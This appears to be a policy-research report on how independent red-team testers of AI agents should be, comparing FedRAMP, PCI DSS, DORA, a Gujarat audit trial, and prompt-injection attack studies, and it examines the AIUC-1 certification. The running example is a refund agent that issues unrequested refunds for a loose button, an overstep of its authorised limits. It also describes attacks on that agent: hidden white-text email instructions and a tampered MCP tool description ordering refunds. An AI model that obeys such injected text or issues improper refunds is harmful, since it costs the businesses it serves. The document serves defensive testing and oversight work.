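Under NIST's CA-2, the authorising official approves the assessment plan before work begins. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring* also requires the results to be sent to FedRAMP and to the agencies that use the service.

According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, assessors no longer write a separate plan or report, or recommend for or against certification, when FedRAMP makes the official assessment itself. Instead, they give their findings to the cloud provider, which keeps them in its own security record. The provider may change the formatting but not the substance, and the assessor must check that the findings appear there intact. An agency that sponsors a service under the older procedure can still ask for the traditional plan and report.

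Because the findings reach FedRAMP through the developer, the new procedure offers less managerial independence than IEEE 1012 requires. FedRAMP partly makes up for this by expecting the assessor to take part in its review and explain any concerns, although the client that hired the assessor also takes part. In another preview of its guidance, FedRAMP said that collaboration does not weaken independence as long as assessors keep enough distance to challenge the provider and report disagreements plainly.

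From December 2026, FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) will require providers to keep looking for weaknesses, and it lists penetration testing among the suitable methods. Attacks on the refund agent by the provider's own red team could still count towards this requirement.

It is less clear whether an internal team could also satisfy CA-8(1), the requirement for independent penetration testers. Under Rev5, a type of FedRAMP certification based on NIST's controls, the outside assessor must examine CA-8(1) every year for Classes C and D. Examining a control does not necessarily mean carrying out the attacks, and NIST allows independent testers to come from inside an organisation. But the older training material put a penetration tester on the assessor's team, so a provider would be unwise to assume that FedRAMP will accept an internal test.

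FedRAMP also tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", meaning requirements that do not appear in writing on its website. This protects providers from arbitrary demands, but it could limit tests of an AI agent. An assessor who wanted to test whether the refund agent pays out for a loose button would have to connect that test to a written rule, possibly the duty to check that a provider's documented security measures work. The assessor would have good grounds for the test if the developer had listed "refunds only after a return or a confirmed loss" among those measures, but a much weaker case otherwise.

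### An internal tester for payment cards

A business that accepts payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A council founded by the major card companies publishes the standard, and businesses agree to it in their contracts with banks and card companies. Requirement 11.4 of version 4.0.1, published in 2024, calls for penetration tests from inside and outside the network at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change. The business must correct exploitable weaknesses and repeat the test to confirm the repair.

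Under the payment card standard, PCI DSS, a qualified employee or a qualified outsider may run the test if they have "organisational independence". The tester does not need to work for a firm that the PCI Security Standards Council has approved to assess compliance with the standard.

The standard's glossary describes organisational independence as a structure that prevents a conflict of interest between the people who do an activity and the people who assess it. The council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017) takes this to mean that the tester must be separate from the management of the target systems. Even an outside firm can fail this requirement. For example, a company that assesses a shop's compliance may not also run the penetration test if it helped to install, maintain or support the systems being tested.

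This is a much looser standard than FedRAMP's. Requirement 11.4 lets the business control the tester's budget and gives the tester no right to report to anyone outside. The business also writes the test method, which must cover critical systems and the whole boundary of the cardholder data environment, the part of the business that stores, processes or transmits card data. The business must keep the results for at least 12 months. An outside assessor may read them during a compliance review, but many smaller merchants assess their own compliance with a questionnaire, so their results may never leave the company.

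A red team in another department of the refund agent's developer could therefore qualify if it had the skills and did not report to whoever manages the agent and its payment connection. If the head of engineering ran both teams, the red team would have little real independence. The guidance is harder to apply when the shop buys the agent from a software company that also maintains it. The example of the compliance firm suggests that the software company should not do the test, even through a separate department, but the guidance does not address that arrangement.

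Requirement 11.4 may not cover the agent at all. If the agent sends the payment provider only an order number and an amount, and never handles a card number, it could fall outside the cardholder data environment. The standard would then require a penetration test of the agent only if it could affect the security of that environment. An improper refund costs the shop money but need not expose card details, which PCI DSS exists to protect.

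If the agent does fall within the test, the tester can use the standard's list of common software attacks, which includes injection flaws and abuse of business logic, meaning the misuse of a system's normal functions. White text in an email could count as injection and a false claim about a lost parcel as abuse of business logic, although the list was probably written with database commands and manipulated web requests in mind. The refund for a loose button fits neither category, because nobody attacks the agent.

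### Attacks on live systems at EU financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It provides for two levels of testing. The first, which includes ordinary penetration tests, falls under Article 24, which requires all but the smallest firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers must be independent, but they can be employees if the firm gives them enough resources and avoids conflicts of interest.

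Articles 26 and 27 add threat-led penetration testing for firms that the authorities select based on their importance and risk. Testers imitate attackers who might plausibly target the firm, and they attack the live systems that serve its customers. The firm normally does this at least every three years, though its supervisor can ask for more or fewer tests.

The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and the national central banks published in 2018. Originally, TIBER-EU allowed only outside companies to gather intelligence about likely attackers and carry out the attack. DORA relaxed this rule for the attack, and the European Central Bank revised TIBER-EU in 2025 to match. The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2025/1190.

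A small control team inside the firm organises the test in secret so that the firm's defenders do not know it is coming. An intelligence provider studies the firm and proposes attack scenarios. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks, then review what happened with the defenders. Staff from the responsible authority follow the test throughout.

A firm may use its own employees as testers only if the authority approves and verifies that the firm has set aside enough resources and avoided conflicts of interest in designing and carrying out the test. The delegated regulation requires an internal team to have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm, or for a technology provider in the same corporate group, for the previous 12 months. The 12-month requirement presumably stops a firm from hiring consultants shortly before a test and counting them as internal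 testers.

A firm with approval to use internal testers must still use external ones for every third test. On the normal three-year cycle, external testers might therefore test the firm only once in nine years. Banks that EU law classes as "significant", which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use external testers every time. The best-known threshold is €30 billion in assets, but a smaller bank can qualify for other reasons, such as its importance to a national economy.

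Article 27 requires the threat intelligence to come from outside the firm whenever internal testers carry out the attack. It doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that the intelligence determines which attacks the testers try. A bank's own staff may worry most about stolen passwords because they have spent years defending against them. If an outside provider reports that criminals now hide instructions in emails to AI agents, the internal testers have a reason to try that too. Outside intelligence thus gives the test some independence even when employees carry it out.

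The firm identifies which critical or important functions the test should cover, its board approves the document that describes them, and the authority validates the scope. After the test, the firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the problems. The authority then confirms in writing that the test met the requirements, which allows authorities in other EU countries to accept it.

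The shop is not a financial firm, so these rules would not apply to it, but they would apply to an EU bank that used a similar agent to handle disputed card payments. A red team from another department of the bank could run the ordinary yearly test if it had no conflict of interest. It could run a threat-led test only if the bank were not a significant one and the authority approved, and even then only two of every three such tests. A threat-led test might also leave out the agent unless the authority accepted that the agent supports a critical or important function.

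If the bank bought the agent, the software company's red team would be external to the bank but would be testing its own employer's product. An authority concerned about conflicts of interest would have good reason to refuse such a team, even though it might seem to qualify as "external".

### The regimes compared

| Rules | Internal tester allowed? | Main conditions | Frequency | Who sets the scope | Who sees the results |
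|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, CA-2(1) and CA-8(1) | Yes | No actual or perceived conflict of interest; authorising official accepts the level of independence | The agency decides | The agency; the authorising official approves the assessment plan | The officials the agency names |
| FedRAMP, yearly assessment | No | Recognised outside assessor; two-year gap after advising on the service | Every year for Classes B to D | FedRAMP's published rules; an agency can ask for more under the older procedure | The provider, FedRAMP and agency customers |
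| PCI DSS 11.4 | Yes | Qualified, and separate from the management of the target systems | Every 12 months and after significant changes | The business, subject to minimum coverage | The business, and its compliance assessor if it has one |
| DORA, threat-led tests | Yes, except at significant banks | Authority's approval; no conflicts of interest; outside threat intelligence; external testers every third time | Normally at least every three years | The firm proposes and the authority validates | The firm; the authority receives a summary and repair plan |

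Rules that require more independent testers can require less frequent tests. Under EU rules, a significant bank must hire outside testers for a threat-led penetration test, but may wait three years between tests. PCI DSS lets a shop use its own staff, but requires a test every year and after significant changes. For an AI agent that changes often, the requirement to test after significant changes could matter more than the yearly test. A new model would probably count as a significant change, but a new sentence in the prompt might not, even if it told the agent to close cases faster and led to more improper refunds.

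All the rules on penetration testing also assume an attacker. NIST says the purpose of such a test is to find weaknesses that adversaries could exploit, and DORA's threat-led tests begin with intelligence about real adversaries. A fully independent team could meet either set of rules by sending the refund agent malicious emails and false claims, without ever testing the agent with an honest complaint about a loose button.

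## Evidence that an independent tester finds more: auditors in Gujarat and outside attacks on AI defences

The rules on penetration testing are based on the assumption that independence improves a test, but they don't measure by how much. A randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, comes closer to measuring this, though it didn't involve software. In AI, researchers have attacked other people's defences and often found far more weaknesses than the designers reported. The trial is mainly about whether testers report truthfully what they find, while the AI studies are about whether testers find the weaknesses at all.

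### Auditors whom the factories chose and paid

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm. The safeguards look strict on paper. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, a firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certificate.

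Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. A random 240 of them kept the usual system for the two years of the trial, 2009 and 2010. The other 233 had four changes:

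- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that firm.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited factories of this type, returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these re-checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

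Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups. Auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

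Low audit prices suggest that some auditors had never taken the measurements. Factories under the usual system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated the true cost at about 40,000 for a typical textile factory.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some remained, since the auditors' particle readings still clustered below the limit more than the re-check readings did.

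About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new arrangement than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator seldom closed a factory that was slightly over the limit but often acted against one that exceeded it tenfold. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The difference in average pollution also depends on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

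### Why the trial cannot isolate independence

All the auditors in the trial came from outside firms, including those who reported falsely. Being certified third parties did not keep them honest while the factories controlled their income. Cloud providers similarly choose and pay their FedRAMP assessors, although the programme supervises assessors more closely than Gujarat did.

The trial also rules out skill as the main explanation. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups. Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firm over the whole trial and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new arrangement. Taking account of the re-checks, which exist for far fewer readings, makes the result less certain but doesn't change its direction.

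The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new arrangement received all four. There were too few factories to test each change separately. Random assignment and the central pool removed the factory's power over the auditor, which gave the auditor financial independence and part of managerial independence. The re-checks and the bonus are forms of supervision and might have made even a dependent auditor more honest.

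Some of the changes would probably have failed on their own. If a central pool had paid the auditors but factories had still chosen them, lenient firms would have kept winning business. If auditors had been assigned at random but without a minimum fee, they might not have been able to afford the measurements.

The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported under the new arrangement rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that rewarding accuracy had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have changed at the start of that year. Auditors had already reported higher pollution in the first year, when they had random assignment, central pay and re-checks but no bonus. It is not known how much of that increase came from independence.

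Applying the trial to AI agents raises another difficulty. Any trained auditor could measure the smoke from a boiler, so the problem in Gujarat was whether auditors were willing to measure it and report the result. A tester of the refund agent also has to think of an attack that nobody has listed, and being paid from a central pool does not help with that. The trial is most relevant to a tester who finds three improper refunds in a hundred attempts and is tempted to leave them out of the report.

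Re-checks would also be harder to organise. An engineering college can re-check a boiler by measuring it again. A second tester of an AI agent can repeat an attack the first one reported, but if the first reported no successful attacks, the second has to start the search again.

### Twelve AI defences attacked a second time

AI researchers have designed many defences against prompt injection. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model further, and others use a separate filter to detect malicious text. The designers usually test their own defences before publishing them.

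Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve of these defences again. A few were meant to stop "jailbreaks", in which a user tries to get a model to produce content its developer forbids, and the rest to stop prompt injection. In the original tests of most of the twelve, almost no attacks were reported to succeed. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The designers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the new attacks succeeded 96% of the time. PIGuard, a filter, did better but still failed in 71% of cases.

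For agents, the study used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles email, files and bookings. An automated attacker could try up to 800 versions of an attack in each scenario, and the scenario counted as broken if any version worked. A rate of 96% therefore means that the attacker broke 96% of scenarios, not that 96% of malicious emails would succeed. The study also included a competition for human attackers, in which at most 2.4% of submissions against any one model got past a defence called MELON, though 69 submissions still did. The shop could take comfort from the low rate only if an attacker could not keep sending emails.

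Nasr and colleagues also selected which twelve defences to test. They left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads outside material, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks. They would suit the refund agent poorly, since it has to read a complaint before it can decide what to do.

The attackers were not complete outsiders either. Most worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and one of the defences, Model Armor, is a Google product. Chawin Sitawarin had helped to design another, and Sander Schulhoff had published a third, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. Schulhoff also helped to run the human competition, in which participants beat his defence 178 times. The team advised designers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, saying that designers are often in the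 best position to find the weaknesses. This advice counts against the idea that the attackers succeeded mainly because they were outsiders.

### The same testers with better attacks

Outside testers can find more flaws than a builder for reasons unrelated to independence. They may be more skilled, make more attempts or have better access to the system and its documents. They may also adapt their attacks to the defence being tested, while the builder only repeats attacks from an old list.

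Nasr and colleagues provide a way to check this, because they also ran AgentDojo's standard attack, a fixed text that takes no account of the defence. These are the results for agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Scenarios broken by the fixed attack | Scenarios broken by adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
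| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |

The same team attacked the same defences in both columns, so independence cannot explain the difference between them. With a second model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked against any defence, while the adaptive attacks succeeded in between 47% and 81% of scenarios. An independent tester who used only the fixed attack would have found no successful attacks on any of those agents.

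An earlier government test measured the effect of adapting attacks separately from the effect of repeating them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in January 2025, describes tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is long out of date, but the method is still useful. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop it. In a separate comparison, repeating unchanged attacks 25 times raised average success across five malicious tasks from 57% to 80%. Government staff ran all these tests, so the testers' independence from Anthropic did not vary.

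More recent agents show the same pattern. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, and the original attacks succeeded on at most 4% of them. When the attacker could revise each attack up to 64 times, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%, depending on the agent. Attacks that had to change data in an application, such as by issuing an improper refund, succeeded less often, on 8% to 91% of tasks. The study did not test revision and extra attempts separately, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

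The number of rounds a tester runs can matter even when the attacker is already adapting. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated campaigns of 500 rounds against each defence. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement lasted 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so a tester with a budget of 200 rounds would have passed them. Extra effort does not always find a weakness, however. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

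In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% with the full budget. It was also the strongest automated attacker. Testers who attack an agent with its own model may share its blind spots, but this result shows that they can still find many of its weaknesses. Weaker attacking models did worse against the same targets, which is evidence that an attacker's skill matters separately from its independence.

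Access to information about the defence had a smaller but clear effect in one of the comparisons by Nasr and colleagues. Their automated attacker broke 76% of scenarios protected by MELON when it had no information about how the defence worked, and 95% when it had the published description and the code. An outside firm that sees only the refund agent's chat window might therefore find less than the developer's own team, even if it is free to report what it finds.

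Two groups of outsiders can also get different results for the same defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested MELON, PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, among others, and adaptive attacks on these three succeeded at most 50% of the time. On one small model, the best attack's average success rate across all the defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when it could adapt, a much smaller increase than in the 2025 study. The models and the attackers both differed, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other, but a shop would get a more comforting report from one team than from the other. Outsiders can also have interests of their own. The 2026 paper proposes a new defence, which gave its authors a reason to show that older ones fail.

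*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues, in an earlier study, also broke all eight of the agent defences they examined, with success rates above 50%. These repeated results make it unlikely that the 2025 team was just lucky in its choice of targets. They do not show whether the designers would have found the same weaknesses with the same attacks and budget.

### Competitions with thousands of attackers

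Public competitions bring in many more outside attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents used 22 models in 44 simulated settings, with tools for tasks such as shopping and handling medical records. More than 60,000 attempts (about 3%) succeeded, and attackers got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had specified.

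Attacks through material the agent read succeeded in 27% of sessions, compared with 6% for attacks in direct conversation. If the same held for the refund agent, testers would have reason to spend more time on the email with white text than on the lying customer.

The competition awarded $171,800 in prizes for successful attacks, whereas an auditor under Gujarat's usual system could win more business with a clean report. The event was not fully independent, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped to sponsor it and their models were among the targets. Government institutes in the UK and the US coordinated the judging, which gave the companies less control over what counted as a success.

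Zou and colleagues did not compare the competitors with the companies' own testers, who may have already known about many of the weaknesses or might have found them with the same number of attempts. A crowd also differs from an ordinary security firm. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, human attackers together broke all 29 scenarios that an automated attacker also tried, while the automated attacker broke 69% of them. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75% and the other two did worse than the automated attacker, so a shop that hired one outside expert could have got a better or worse result than the automated attacker's, depending on whom it hired.

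Gray Swan has since repeated the exercise. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper by researchers at Gray Swan, Meta and other organisations, describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply. The success rate was again about 3%, but the scenarios and the definition of success had changed, so the similar rates do not show that agents had failed to improve.

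CAISI, which helped to analyse the data, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attackers beat every model at least once. Some models failed far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. A tester who reuses old attacks found on weak models may therefore learn little about a strong one.

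The competition now recurs, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection and other AI companies are also sponsoring a three-week contest in which participants attack agents in the form that customers use. This would test agents in conditions closer to real tool access than the 2025 competition, which used simulated tools, but the companies under test are still providing money.

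### An experiment that would isolate independence

None of the AI studies changed the testers' independence while keeping everything else the same:

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, firms in both groups | Who chose and paid the auditor; re-checks; later a bonus | The audit firm |
| Nasr and colleagues, fixed and adaptive attacks | Adaptation and number of attempts | The testers and the defences |
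| Nasr and colleagues, attacks on MELON | Knowledge of the defence | The testers and the defence |
| CAISI, new attacks | Adaptation to the model | The model and the testers' independence |
| CAISI, 25 attempts | Number of attempts | The attacks and the model |
| *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* | Number of queries; strength of the attacking model | The defending models |

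The 1999 software experiment by Arthur and colleagues did vary independence, but in only two development efforts. A larger experiment on AI agents would have one advantage over the trial in Gujarat, because researchers can copy an agent exactly and many teams can attack the same one without interfering with each other.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) already sets out part of the method for an experiment on independence. Its protocol tests every defence on the same 97 tasks and 629 security cases from AgentDojo, and the attacker always knows the defence's policy. It also measures how much useful work the agent can still do. The protocol does not specify who employs the attackers or who sees their results first, and an experiment on independence would have to vary both.

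To test the effect of financial and managerial independence, researchers could recruit several dozen security firms and randomly assign each to one of two contracts for testing a copy of the refund agent. Under the first contract, the developer pays the firm, reviews its draft report and decides whether to hire it for a second, real job. Under the second, a central body pays the same fee, receives the report directly and assigns the next job at random. All firms would have the same time limit, number of attempts, documents and tool access. Neither contract would include a bonus for findings, since the bonus in Gujarat seems to have had an effect of its own.

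The test environment should record every tool call. Researchers could then compare the number of improper refunds each firm caused with the number it reported. If the firms under the first contract caused as many as the other firms but reported fewer, the developer's influence would be affecting their honesty, as the factories' influence affected the auditors' honesty in Gujarat. If they also caused fewer, they would probably have searched less hard or avoided the most promising attacks. The tasks should include honest customer requests as well as attacks, because an agent can misuse its tools even when nobody has asked it to.

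Technical independence needs a different comparison, because researchers cannot make the people who built an agent unfamiliar with it. They could have several groups of engineers each build an agent, then ask every engineer to attack their own group's agent and another group's. Half the engineers would attack their own first, so that practice did not favour either test. Each engineer would bring the same skill to both tests, and everyone would have the same documents. Builders would still know undocumented things about their own agent, so the result would show whether a fresh view helps testers more than that familiarity does. Developers face this trade-off when they decide who should test.

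Both experiments would need many testers because individual attackers vary so much. Having each security firm work under both contracts, on different agents, would help, much as some audit firms in Gujarat worked in both groups. The firms might guess the purpose of the study and behave better than usual under the first contract, which would make the experiment understate the value of independence.

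## AIUC-1: a certificate that requires outside tests of tool calls

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. To earn its certificate, a developer must have outsiders test its agent's tool calls at least every three months. None of the penetration-testing rules for federal agencies, payment cards or EU banks requires this. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched the standard in July 2025. One of its founders, Rajiv Dattani, used to be chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI companies' models, according to Insurance Journal (2025). AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. Dattani's co-founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". AIUC's critics doubt that these incentives are strong enough to ensure honest testing.

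### What the standard requires of tool calls

AIUC updates the standard every quarter. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the requirements from the 15 July 2026 release. Under each requirement, AIUC lists measures that a developer should or may take.

Requirement D004 says that the developer must appoint expert third parties to test the agent's tool calls for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an entry in myctrl.tools' online catalogue of security controls, lists D004 as mandatory. The developer proves compliance with a third-party report that must give the risks tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for repairs. D004 sets no minimum number of test attempts and no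 maximum failure rate.

D004 also does not define independence. The developer only has to keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence. D004 does not prohibit any financial ties, and it has no equivalent of FedRAMP's two-year gap between advising on a service and assessing it. AIUC is more precise in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, where it says that assessors should be independent of the system's development and operation and that their conflicts of interest should be transparent.

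Requirement D003 covers the controls that are tested under D004. The developer should restrict the agent to approved tools, check the inputs of each call before running it, cap the number and value of transactions, and log every call. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional. AIUC's submission uses the example of an unauthorised refund to show how the two requirements work together. Under D003, the developer of a refund agent would supply the agent's tool settings, transaction limits and call log. Under D004, a tester would then try to make the agent issue unauthorised refunds.

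Requirement B001 covers attacks more generally, including prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls, and also calls for tests at least once a quarter. Its title refers to "third-party testing", but its measures do not include appointing an outside tester or recording the tester's independence. However, AIUC counts B001 among its external evaluations, so it evidently expects someone outside the developer to run the tests.

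For the refund agent, the white-text email would fall mainly under B001. The unrequested refund for a loose button would fall under D004, which covers unauthorised actions whether or not anyone attacks the agent. But D004 bases the scope of the test on a "risk taxonomy", a list of possible harms ranked by severity, which the developer must write under another requirement, C001. If the developer lists fraud by customers but not unnecessary refunds to honest ones, a tester could follow the list and never send the agent an ordinary complaint.

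### Tools reached through the Model Context Protocol

Many agents use tools that run on other companies' servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting to them. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, the agent's software opens a session with an MCP server, requests a list of its tools and then sends tool calls. The model uses the descriptions in this list to decide which tool to use, so a server's owner can influence an agent by changing a description.

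Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that AIUC added controls for MCP in a quarterly update as the protocol became widespread. In the July 2026 release, requirement D003 includes restricting tool calls to approved MCP servers. B006, on unauthorised actions, applies the same restriction to the agent's wider access. B008 includes authenticating and encrypting connections to the servers.

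These measures deal better with unknown servers than with approved ones that change. Suppose the shop connects its refund agent to a delivery company's MCP server to track parcels. The server is on the approved list and the connection is secure. A month later, an attacker breaks into the server and adds a line to the tracking tool's description telling agents to refund any late parcel before checking its location. Monitoring tool descriptions for unauthorised changes would catch this, but AIUC lists that measure as optional. An outside test might also miss the change if the last one took place before the attack and the next is two months away.

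If the developer switches the agent to a new model, the agent could also run for up to three months before an outsider tests it with that model. Requirement E004 tells the developer to decide which changes need formal approval, and these should include a new model, a material change to the system prompt and the removal of a safeguard. C002 requires internal tests before such a change goes live, but neither requirement calls for a new outside test. E004 does not specifically mention adding a tool, although a new tool might count as a change to the user's workflow. AIUC's advice to financial regulators goes further and lists changes to tools, permissions and transaction limits among the events that should prompt a reassessment.

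### From scope to certificate

Suppose a software company develops the refund agent and wants a certificate to show to shops. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks once the company has decided which agent to certify, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC accredited.

The software company largely controls that choice. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has followed earlier security certifications, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools, data and uses the certificate covers. The auditor also has some say. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, writes in *AIUC-1 Certification Services* that it reviews the system's architecture with the client at this stage. AIUC also has a method for deciding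 which requirements apply, based on what the agent can do and where it runs. The vendor therefore could not easily avoid D004 for an agent that issues refunds, but it might leave the delivery company's MCP server out of scope.

AIUC staff then compare the agent with the standard and help the software company close any gaps. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Dattani said that the largest customer needed only a few hours of engineering work, while AIUC helped the smallest, which had two or three employees, build the required safeguards and fix the faults that its tests had found.

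Next, AIUC attacks the agent. This makes AIUC the "expert third party" that D004 requires, although the wording of D004 would allow another firm to do the work. Mindgard says the library contains more than 5,000 test scenarios, though many are variations on the same attack. Before the certificate is issued, the software company can repair the weaknesses that AIUC finds.

The software company chooses an accredited auditor to examine the evidence. Sensiba says the evidence includes production code, configuration and logs as well as documents. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI, the British standards body, audits only policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC reviews the auditor's report and issues a certificate that lasts a year. AIUC must then repeat its tests every quarter.

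| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard and accredit auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the agent and tools covered | The developer, in discussion with the auditor |
| List the risks to test | The developer |
| Find gaps and help to close them | AIUC; the auditor may also point out gaps |
| Attack the agent | AIUC |
| Examine the evidence | An accredited auditor chosen by the developer |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
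| Design and price the optional insurance | AIUC |
| Pay insurance claims | An insurance company |

This division of work makes the records of independence a weak safeguard. If the auditor checks them, it is judging the independence of AIUC, which accredited it and can presumably withdraw the accreditation.

The certificate also applies to the software company's product, which a shop may set up differently. A shop that raised the refund limit from $200 to $2,000 would be running a version of the agent that AIUC had not tested. AIUC warns financial firms that a provider's certificate does not show whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. Kvist said in the interview that AIUC was experimenting with certificates for individual deployments, such as a customer-service agent at one bank.

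### The objection to one company in every role

Zeltser's main criticism is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He cites security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. If the refund agent fails its tests, AIUC may lose a certification fee and an insurance customer. If many agents fail, developers may decide the standard is too strict and stop using it.

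Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies that rated their debt, which contributed to inflated ratings. Auditors face similar pressure under AIUC-1 because the developer chooses them and they compete for repeat business, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC's own scheme, because if its test library lacks a certain kind of hidden instruction, every certified agent may have the same untested weakness.

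Kvist responded to the comparison with credit ratings by saying that the rating agencies had little to lose but their reputation, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". He pointed to the UL mark on electrical products, which grew out of a laboratory that insurers funded because they were paying for fires. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him, raised the comparison but had also invested in AIUC.

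UL is a better precedent for insurers paying for tests than for AIUC's arrangement. According to Kvist, insurers set up UL to reduce their own losses. Under AIUC-1, the developer pays for the tests, and AIUC earns money from both the certificate and the insurance.

### Who pays when a certified agent fails

AIUC issued its first insurance policy in February 2026 to ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) lists financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by the model), leaked data and unauthorised advice among the risks it covers. Why You Should Join's favourable profile of the company, *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, gives a longer list for AIUC's insurance in general, including "faulty tool actions". An improper refund seems to fit that description,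 though the outcome of a claim would depend on the policy's wording.

An insurer, not AIUC, pays these claims. Dattani said in the interview that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that arranges and prices insurance on behalf of an insurer. The insurer would pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so AIUC would earn little or nothing after large losses. Mindgard likewise says that AIUC earns commission, some of which may depend on results, while a licensed insurer such as Beazley pays the claims. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, links the insurance to the Lloyd's of London insurance market.

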